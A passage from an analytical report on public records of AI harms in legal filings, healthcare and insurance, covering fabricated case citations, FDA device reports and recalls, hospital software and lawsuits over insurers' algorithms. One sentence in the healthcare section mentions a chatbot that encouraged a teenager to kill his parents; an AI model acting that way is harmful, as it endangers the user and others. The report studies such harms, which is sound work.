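| 60% | 1.5 | 7 times as many |
| 70% | 1.3 | 4.5 times as many |
| 80% | 1.1 | 2.6 times as many |

Small firms are over-represented unless they employ at least 91% of these lawyers. But the number of lawyers is a rough measure of exposure, because many lawyers at large firms negotiate deals and never file a brief. A comparison per brief might show a smaller gap.

There is little sign that small firms have more incidents because they use AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students hired for the summer, said they used AI at work. Large firms hire many of these students, so AI use there is unlikely to be rare. But the survey does not show how often anyone uses AI to draft briefs.

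Cheaper tools probably account for part of the difference. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT. By October 2026, Vaquill had also found products made for lawyers in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer entries that named a tool, compared with about 57 for ChatGPT and other GPT models. We can't turn these numbers into error rates without knowing how many briefs lawyers draft with each product.

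Weaker checking is the most plausible of the three explanations, because it would let through errors from any tool. A solo lawyer has no colleague to read the draft, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Lawyers caught with fake citations often say they were short of time. They have an obvious interest in offering an excuse, but Pfefferkorn also describes heavy caseloads and little support as common in small practices. Cost is still a poor excuse for citing a case that does not exist, because anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, a public collection of court opinions.

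Small firms may also face more scrutiny. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases and the defendant in 31%. If small plaintiffs' firms often face companies with larger legal teams, their opponents have more people and better databases for catching mistakes. Part of the gap would then come from a higher recording probability rather than a higher harm rate.

People representing themselves account for more of these cases than lawyers do. Pfefferkorn found 160 US cases involving them, compared with the 114 involving lawyers. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 and 587. People without a lawyer often cannot afford a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Their cases affect comparisons between sectors because a person using ChatGPT to fight an eviction is not a legal services business. If cases are counted by who used the AI, the US total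 for legal services falls from 1,492 to about 600.

### How often the tools are wrong

AI products for legal research look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A Stanford study published in 2025 found that several of them, including products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Lawyers and courts continue to quote this range, as does UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), but the study tested older versions of the products.

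A newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), also found many errors. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The tools failed in opposite ways, with Westlaw's giving 596 false positives, which were laws that did not exist or did not apply, and LexisNexis's missing 71% of the laws it should have found.

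The comparison was somewhat unfair to both products. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also contained mistakes. Afane and colleagues corrected for these only when scoring STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and its score rose from 83% to 92%. The commercial products might also have scored higher with the same correction. The test also covers wrong answers about the law in general, so its error rates cannot be compared with the 17% to 33% in the earlier study.

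Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots by asking eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the kinds of legal documents that had got people into trouble, then checking more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

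Liu and colleagues concluded that better models would not solve the problem by themselves. But their series ends in late 2025, so it neither contradicts nor confirms Charlotin's view that improved models explain the fall in cases during 2026. A similar test of the latest models would help to settle the question.

AI can also help with checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added examples that AI had written. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms, with 76% of its flags correct, but found only 63% of the errors. Missing data caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that were not in CourtListener, and one weaker model marked two-thirds of them as fake.

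### Sanctions, court rules and malpractice

Most lawyers in the database have not faced professional discipline. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries. It found that 158 entries listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a high of about $110,000 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

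The penalty often depends on what the lawyer does after someone spots the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, fined them $2,500 each, and said that an early admission might have helped. In *Couvrette*, the judge called it a cover-up when the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar supposed correction in Delaware, where a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

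Judges differ in how strict they are. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy case in which one appeals judge found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions, but the majority only told the lawyer to be more careful. Courts also tend to be lenient with people who represent themselves. An early version of Charlotin's database listed 27 such cases from 12 to 22 January 2026; 15 ended in a warning and three in an order to pay.

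Courts and bar associations have started to state the duty to check in their rules. California's courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address invented content, and the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

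It is hard to tell whether any of this deters lawyers. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite years of news stories and warnings. The number of cases has fallen since then, but that could be because models have improved.

A fine does not compensate the client whose case the lawyer damaged. To get compensation, the client usually has to bring a malpractice claim and show that the error changed the result or caused some other loss. Charlotin's database records fines and professional sanctions but not malpractice claims, so it cannot show how many clients have sued. Clients may also settle with a lawyer's insurer without going to court. Some judges, including Castel in *Mata*, have ordered lawyers to tell their clients what happened, which lets the clients consider a claim.

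### Errors that no opponent reads

Even within the courts, the record is incomplete. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This ratio is not an error rate for AI, because many of the 40 million cases will have ended without a legal brief, and nobody knows how many briefs involved AI or how many hallucinations went unnoticed. Most US cases are in state courts, whose records are more scattered than federal ones. If neither side has a lawyer, there may be no opponent who knows how to check a citation.

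Opponents catch invented cases more easily than misused ones, because a search shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Demir found that in 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database, a party had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Many more such errors probably go unrecorded, because human lawyers also stretch precedents and a judge may take the error for an ordinary weak argument. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking a legal research product about temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that misdescribed a real case.

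Opposing lawyers have no reason to point out errors that help their side. Hicks reports that in a test by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have contested or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. When a filing contains errors like these, the client may never learn why the case went badly.

Much legal work never reaches a court. If AI leaves a liability cap out of a contract, the other side may notice and say nothing because the omission helps it. The side that needed the cap may not discover the mistake until a dispute arises years later. If the dispute goes to private arbitration or the parties settle, there may be no public decision to collect.

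Legal advice gets even less scrutiny, since often only the client reads it, and clients pay for advice because they cannot easily judge the law themselves. For example, a company might use a state-by-state survey, like those Afane and colleagues tested, to decide which rules apply to its staff in each state. If the survey misses a rule, the company may not find out until a worker complains or a regulator investigates, and by then nobody may remember that the answer came from an AI tool.

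## What do injury reports and recalls show about AI in healthcare?

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must report injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if there is no lawsuit or press coverage. But the rule covers only products that the FDA regulates as devices, which excludes much of the AI that doctors and patients use.

| Type of AI | Examples | Duty to report harm to the FDA | Main public records |
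|---|---|---|---|
| Devices cleared by the FDA | Software that marks suspected tumours on scans, surgical navigation | Yes | Injury and malfunction reports, recalls |
| Hospital software that needs no clearance | Note-taking tools, patient summaries, some risk alerts | No | Studies by hospital researchers, lawsuits, consumer protection cases |
| General chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini | No | Published tests, news stories |

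Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 cleared AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which usually doesn't require a trial on patients.

### How an injury becomes a report

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Suppose a glucose monitor gives a diabetic patient a wrong reading and the patient takes too much insulin. The patient or the hospital may tell the manufacturer, which must report any death or serious injury the device may have caused, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting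 duties too, and doctors can report voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's glucose monitor. The paper warns against concluding that either is unsafe, because MAUDE does not show how often people use a device and some manufacturers may report more diligently than others. It also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems inconsistent with the paper's own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%.

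The sample contained 857 reports categorised as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither report indicated that the monitor was to blame. One injury involved HeartFlow's software for analysing blood flow to the heart. In 2019 a patient received a negative result, then developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow traced the false negative to a human analyst's mistake.

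An AI failure can also be hard to identify from a report, because the event type does not separate the AI from the rest of the device. More detailed problem codes exist, but the software code covers both ordinary programs and AI, as Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Many fields are also blank. None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for devices in general.

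Some AI errors do not look like malfunctions. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working well, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but nobody can see that from a report about one patient. Nor can they see from one such report that software has become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or that it works worse for one ethnic group. Babic and colleagues point out that if doctors ignore a tool because they find it useless, nobody has much reason to file a report.

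Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may involve hardware faults, users' mistakes or AI errors that nobody recognised.

Manufacturers often dispute the reports that do concern AI. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the data appeared on screen or to confused users, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

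### TruDi: more reports after AI, but why?

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, including one of an injury. Since the change, the FDA has received at least 100 reports, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. The average rose from about three reports a year to about 25.

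Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 are suing in Texas. Each says TruDi contributed to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and that AI made the system less reliable. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

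The increase would be strong evidence against the AI if surgeons had used TruDi equally often before and after 2021, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used it nine times as often afterwards, the number of reports per operation hardly changed. Hospitals and Acclarent may also have become more willing to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. A new version of a product can also differ from the old one in other ways.

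Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead concern the instrument's position, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The AI features could still have interfered with the tracking or led surgeons to trust the display too much, but the reports do not show that either happened.

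According to a September 2023 recall, certain versions of the TruDi software could show the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong position. The FDA record lists leaks of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull as possible harms. The FDA attributes the fault to software, and the manufacturer did not mention AI in its stated reason. The fault involved a curette, so it does not explain the two strokes, which both followed procedures in which surgeons widen the sinus opening with a balloon. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the software.

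To tell whether AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need to know how many operations used each software version and which features the surgeon had switched on. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that reports of AI incidents include the product version, the AI's output, what the user did in response and, where possible, a measure of how much the product was used. With that information, investigators could use the TruDi reports to compare reported injuries per operation across software versions.

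The AIID did not create an entry for the June 2022 operation until 28 March 2026, almost four years later and seven weeks after the Reuters story. The FDA had been receiving reports about TruDi throughout those years.

### Recalls and clinical testing

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than an injury report, because the manufacturer has to identify a problem and act on it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market. This means that recalls of AI devices tend to come earlier, not that AI devices have twice as many recalls.

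Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events, and delayed or lost functions caused 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably have little to do with AI. Manufacturers supplied these causes, and the study did not assess whether the AI was at fault.

Among the 60 recalled devices, those with no reported clinical validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Public companies may also sell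 more of each device, which would give faults more chances to appear. The study did not measure how much each device was used.

Ren and colleagues examined 903 AI devices up to the end of August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The two samples overlap heavily, so they are not independent evidence, but the newer study gives recall rates by type of device.

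| Type of device | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, clinically tested devices have a recall rate two-thirds lower than other devices, but the difference shrinks after accounting for hardware and other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall in the first year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap almost completely. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but these data cannot show by how much. Hardware has the clearest association with recalls. After adjustment, devices with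 hardware have over four times the recall rate of those without it, so many recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI.

The studies also show that injury reports are far from complete. Only 52 of the 903 devices had any matching report in MAUDE. Of the 43 devices with a recall, 22 had no match either in MAUDE or among the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Among the recalled devices that did have a match, the most common problems were in how people used the device, which affected 12 of them. Recall data are incomplete too, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. A company that corrects its algorithm in a routine update may therefore leave no trace in these data.

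### Hospital software that needs no clearance

Hospitals also use AI that never went through FDA clearance, and they may learn how well it works only by testing it themselves. The best-known example is a model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built into its software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. The chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and as high as 0.83 in Epic's own figures. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

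Hospital conditions can also change after such a model goes into use. Sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, because the model did not reliably distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Michigan researchers later found that the original model did no better than chance when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors had started to treat sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected the disease.

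None of this shows how many patients the model harmed. Doctors often recognise sepsis without an alert, so a missed prediction doesn't always delay treatment. But the researchers could compare thousands of scores with what happened to the patients, which would have been impossible with a collection of individual complaints.

AI that writes clinical text has even less of a record. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells a product that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived at least four major hospitals. Pieces must now explain its accuracy measures clearly or have an independent auditor support them, according to Kelley Drye's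 *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its rate is accurate. Healthcare Dive reported that the agreement involved no payment. It lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

The dispute matters because Pieces had generated so many summaries, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would contain 5,400. The AIID has an entry for the settlement over the advertising, but the public record has no count of the errors.

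Recent lawsuits over AI note-taking tools concern consent more than clinical mistakes. These tools record conversations between doctors and patients and draft the medical notes. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic had used Abridge to record his July appointment without permission. He found out when he read his notes, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Other patients filed a similar claim against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, according to TechTarget.

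The plaintiffs in the Sharp case and another Californian suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, also allege that the notes falsely state that patients had agreed to the recording, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If so, patients could easily spot the error because they knew whether anyone had asked them, but few could tell that a note gave the wrong dose or left out a symptom. California law also generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, which gives patients a claim even if their treatment went well. A patient harmed by a wrong note would have to find the error and show that it caused the harm.

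### Patients who ask chatbots

A patient who asks ChatGPT about chest pain may never mention the answer to a doctor. If the advice is wrong and the patient gets worse, the hospital will record a heart attack but nothing that connects it to the chatbot. Much of the public record of bad medical advice from chatbots therefore comes from researchers who test them.

The OECD's incident monitor, AIM, has entries on some of these tests. One, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), covers an independent study in which OpenAI's health tool failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases. Another, *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026), covers several studies that together found problems in about half of chatbots' answers to health questions.

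In *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026), AIM classified a large Oxford-led study as an incident because bad advice "can directly harm users' health". Advice that could harm users fits the OECD's definition of a hazard better than its definition of an incident. Counting such entries as injuries overstates the number of injuries AIM has recorded, although the studies give good reason to think that real users receive dangerous advice.

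### What the incident collections add

For *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) searched 15 public sources for health-related AI incidents. They found 488 records and, after removing duplicates, identified 295 separate incidents from 2012 to 2025. They used a language model to help with the analysis.

| Type of incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic and clinical errors | 120 |
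| Bias, discrimination and unequal access to care | 92 |
| Privacy, data security and surveillance | 77 |

The United States appears in 243 of the 295 incidents and Britain in 57, so some incidents must count for more than one country. The label "health-related" is broad enough to include a recommendation algorithm that showed self-harm tutorials to children and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. A hospital could not have prevented either incident by testing its own software.

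Denecke and colleagues compare their 295 incidents with about 4.4 million reports in MAUDE and suspect that people greatly underreport AI incidents. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the underreporting because MAUDE covers every kind of medical device, and most contain no AI. The 1,401 reports that Reuters linked to AI products are a better match, though most of those do not mention a software problem.

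Healthcare also makes up a small part of the general incident collections. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* reports that AIM recorded 6,926 incidents in 2024, of which 360 (5%) were in healthcare. That is close to healthcare's share of the older sector labels in the AIID.

### The weakest record

Hospital software that needs no regulatory clearance probably has the weakest public record for how widely it is used. In a survey reported by Healthcare Brew (2025), about 88% of 233 health system executives said their organizations used AI, and one supplier's software has produced millions of patient summaries. But the best public evidence about this kind of software is a few validation studies, a settlement over advertising and some lawsuits about consent.

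There is a good case for choosing chatbots instead, because they have far more users and harm from their advice is even harder to trace. But anyone can put medical questions to a chatbot and publish the answers, as researchers now do regularly. Testing a note-taking tool or a sepsis alert under real conditions requires access to a hospital's systems and patient records, which few outsiders have.

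Hospitals could fill much of this gap because they already hold the data. For example, they could compare a sample of AI-drafted notes with recordings of the appointments, if patients agreed and the hospital kept the audio. Comparing the drafts with the versions doctors signed would be easier, but would reveal only the errors the doctors had caught.

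## Why do AI harms in insurance surface through lawsuits?

When an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing home or takes weeks to answer a homeowner's claim for a damaged roof, the customer can't easily find out whether an algorithm played a part. Much of what the public knows about insurers' algorithms comes from lawsuits, because a court can make an insurer hand over its records.

### Where algorithms enter the decision

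| Decision | What software may do | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Estimate how much a customer will cost the insurer | A premium |
| Fraud checks | Pick out claims for closer scrutiny | Delays and extra questions |
| Prior approval | Predict how much care a patient needs | An approval or a refusal |
| Claims | Compare a bill with coverage rules, or value a damaged car | A payment or a refusal |

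All of these outcomes have ordinary causes too. Claims pile up after a hailstorm, and insurers refused to cover treatment long before they had AI. A refusal letter also doesn't have to mention software. The health insurer Cigna says its letters give the specific reason, the coverage policy and how to appeal, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a case against it. A letter could include all of that without revealing that an algorithm picked out the claim.

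Patients who ask an insurer what its AI tool predicted about them may not be told. Customers suing another health insurer, Humana, allege that its staff refuse to give patients the reports its prediction tool produced about them, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

Even people who sue may be wrong that the insurer used an algorithm on them, or unable to prove it. Six customers sued Cigna over its claims software, but the judge dismissed the claims of three after Cigna said it had not used the software on them (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

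### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a former Cigna executive, is a prominent critic of the industry.

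The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of past patients to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Potter says its database covers about six million patients.

Such a prediction can be accurate on average and still be wrong for one person. Suppose patients with a certain fracture typically need 20 days of care. A patient who gets an infection may need 40, and the prediction harms her only if the insurer limits her coverage to 20.

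The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is about five hours on a 20-day projection. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Those who met it can't have corrected many of the tool's mistakes, unless stays that ran longer than projected offset others that ran shorter.

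UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). In 2025 the company asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used the tool in place of doctors for the people named in the lawsuit, but the court refused.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

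### Is nH Predict wrong 90% of the time?

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the insurer knows its model "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). That figure is the alleged share of appeals that patients won, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports the same two figures from the complaint against Humana, so they are probably not separate counts from each insurer's records.

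If both figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody reviews the other 99,800 denials. Assuming every reversal corrects an error, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials are correct, to 99.98%, if they are all wrong.

Estimating the true rate requires knowing how likely wrongly refused patients are to appeal, compared with rightly refused ones. The scenario in each row below would produce exactly 200 appeals and 180 reversals.

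| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrong denials that patients appeal | Correct denials that patients appeal | Wrongly refused patients' likelihood of appealing, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.022% | 81 times as high |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 times as high |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | The same |

The 90% figure applies to all denials only if patients with weak cases appeal as often as patients with strong ones. They probably don't, since a patient whose doctor objects to the denial has more reason to appeal and better evidence, so the true rate is likely to be lower. But for the rate to be as low as 10%, wrongly denied patients would have to be 81 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones. That seems a lot when many of them are old, ill and unfamiliar with the process.

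A reversal is also an imperfect sign that the refusal was wrong. Cigna says its doctors overturn refusals when an appeal supplies new medical information, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the original paperwork. Humana's customers allege that it agrees to pay once a patient appeals to an administrative judge, and so avoids scrutiny of nH Predict. Some patients who lose an appeal may also have needed the care.

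Potter also reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed at least 300,000 denials, nearly a tenth of the total, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. The figures cover every kind of care and include decisions made with and without AI, so they can't show whether software makes more mistakes than people do.

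### The Senate inquiry

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation into how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after hospital stays. According to the Minnesota court's account of the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurance broker NFP says in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* that the report linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials among the largest insurers.

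The increase fits the lawsuit's allegations, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's services and tool together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes soon afterwards. Records from before and after the change would help, and the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies and training documents from January 2017 onwards, despite the company's objection that nothing before July 2019 was relevant.

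### Did a doctor decide?

Humana also used naviHealth and faces a similar case in Kentucky. Its customers allege that naviHealth made nurses and doctors stick to nH Predict's output. They also allege that after a patient won an appeal, Humana and naviHealth asked for updated medical records and issued another denial, which forced the patient to start again.

Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025). It says that doctors make every decision to deny this care, case by case, and that it did not use nH Predict for at least one of the plaintiffs. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four claims continue, including breach of contract and fraud. Its *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent other customers, and Humana until 13 January 2027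 to respond.

Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is simpler. It checks whether Cigna's policy covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the bill. If not, the claim goes to a doctor, who can approve the refusal. Bloomberg Law's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* cites ProPublica's reporting that PxDx refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, and that each refusal took 1.2 seconds. At that speed, Cigna's doctors would have needed only about 100 hours in total for 300,000 claims.

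Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that PxDx speeds up payment for valid claims. It also points out that ProPublica described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the matching rule is sound, a quick refusal can be correct. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", so whether the case belongs in a collection of AI incidents depends on how the collection defines AI.

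In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide. He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he was deciding only whether the case could continue, and he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the original six. Later that month, both sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for those two to ask to represent other customers.

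The surviving claims in all three health cases are largely about who made the decision, not whether patients needed the care. Medicare patients normally have to complete a five-step appeals process before they can challenge a refusal in court. The Humana case got past this requirement because customers could prove that the company broke its promise of an individual assessment without proving that any particular refusal was wrong. So even if the plaintiffs win, the judgment may not show how many people went without care they needed.

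### State Farm and home insurance claims

In June 2021, hail damaged Jacqueline Huskey's roof in Matteson, Illinois. She filed a claim with State Farm and heard nothing for over a month, according to the court's opinion in *Huskey v. State Farm*. She and another Black homeowner, Riian Wynn, allege that the company's algorithms delay Black customers' claims by flagging them for extra scrutiny.

Huskey could not have learned this from her own claim, because any claim can be slow. Wynn compared her treatment with that of a white neighbour, but a difference between two claims could still be due to chance. Testing for discrimination takes data on many customers, and State Farm holds most of that data.

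State Farm asked the court to dismiss the claims. In September 2023 the judge found it plausible that the company's policy was connected to the racial disparities the homeowners described (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms*, 2023). She dismissed part of the case but let it continue under one section of the Fair Housing Act (Sampen, *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability*, 2023).

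The homeowners have struggled to get evidence. In February 2024 a judge noted that the court and both sides were confused about which AI tools State Farm might be using to sort claims, and told the parties to work it out, according to Mealey's *Judge Clarifies Discovery Scope After Confusion About AI Insurance Tools* (2024). In January 2025 the court refused to make State Farm hand over the material the homeowners wanted. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to Haska and Younas's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2026).

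Regulators can also have trouble getting data from insurers. In October 2025, Illinois sued State Farm to obtain home insurance data that the company had allegedly refused to give the state's insurance department, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Sues to Force State Farm to Turn Over Homeowners* (2025).

### What discovery can uncover

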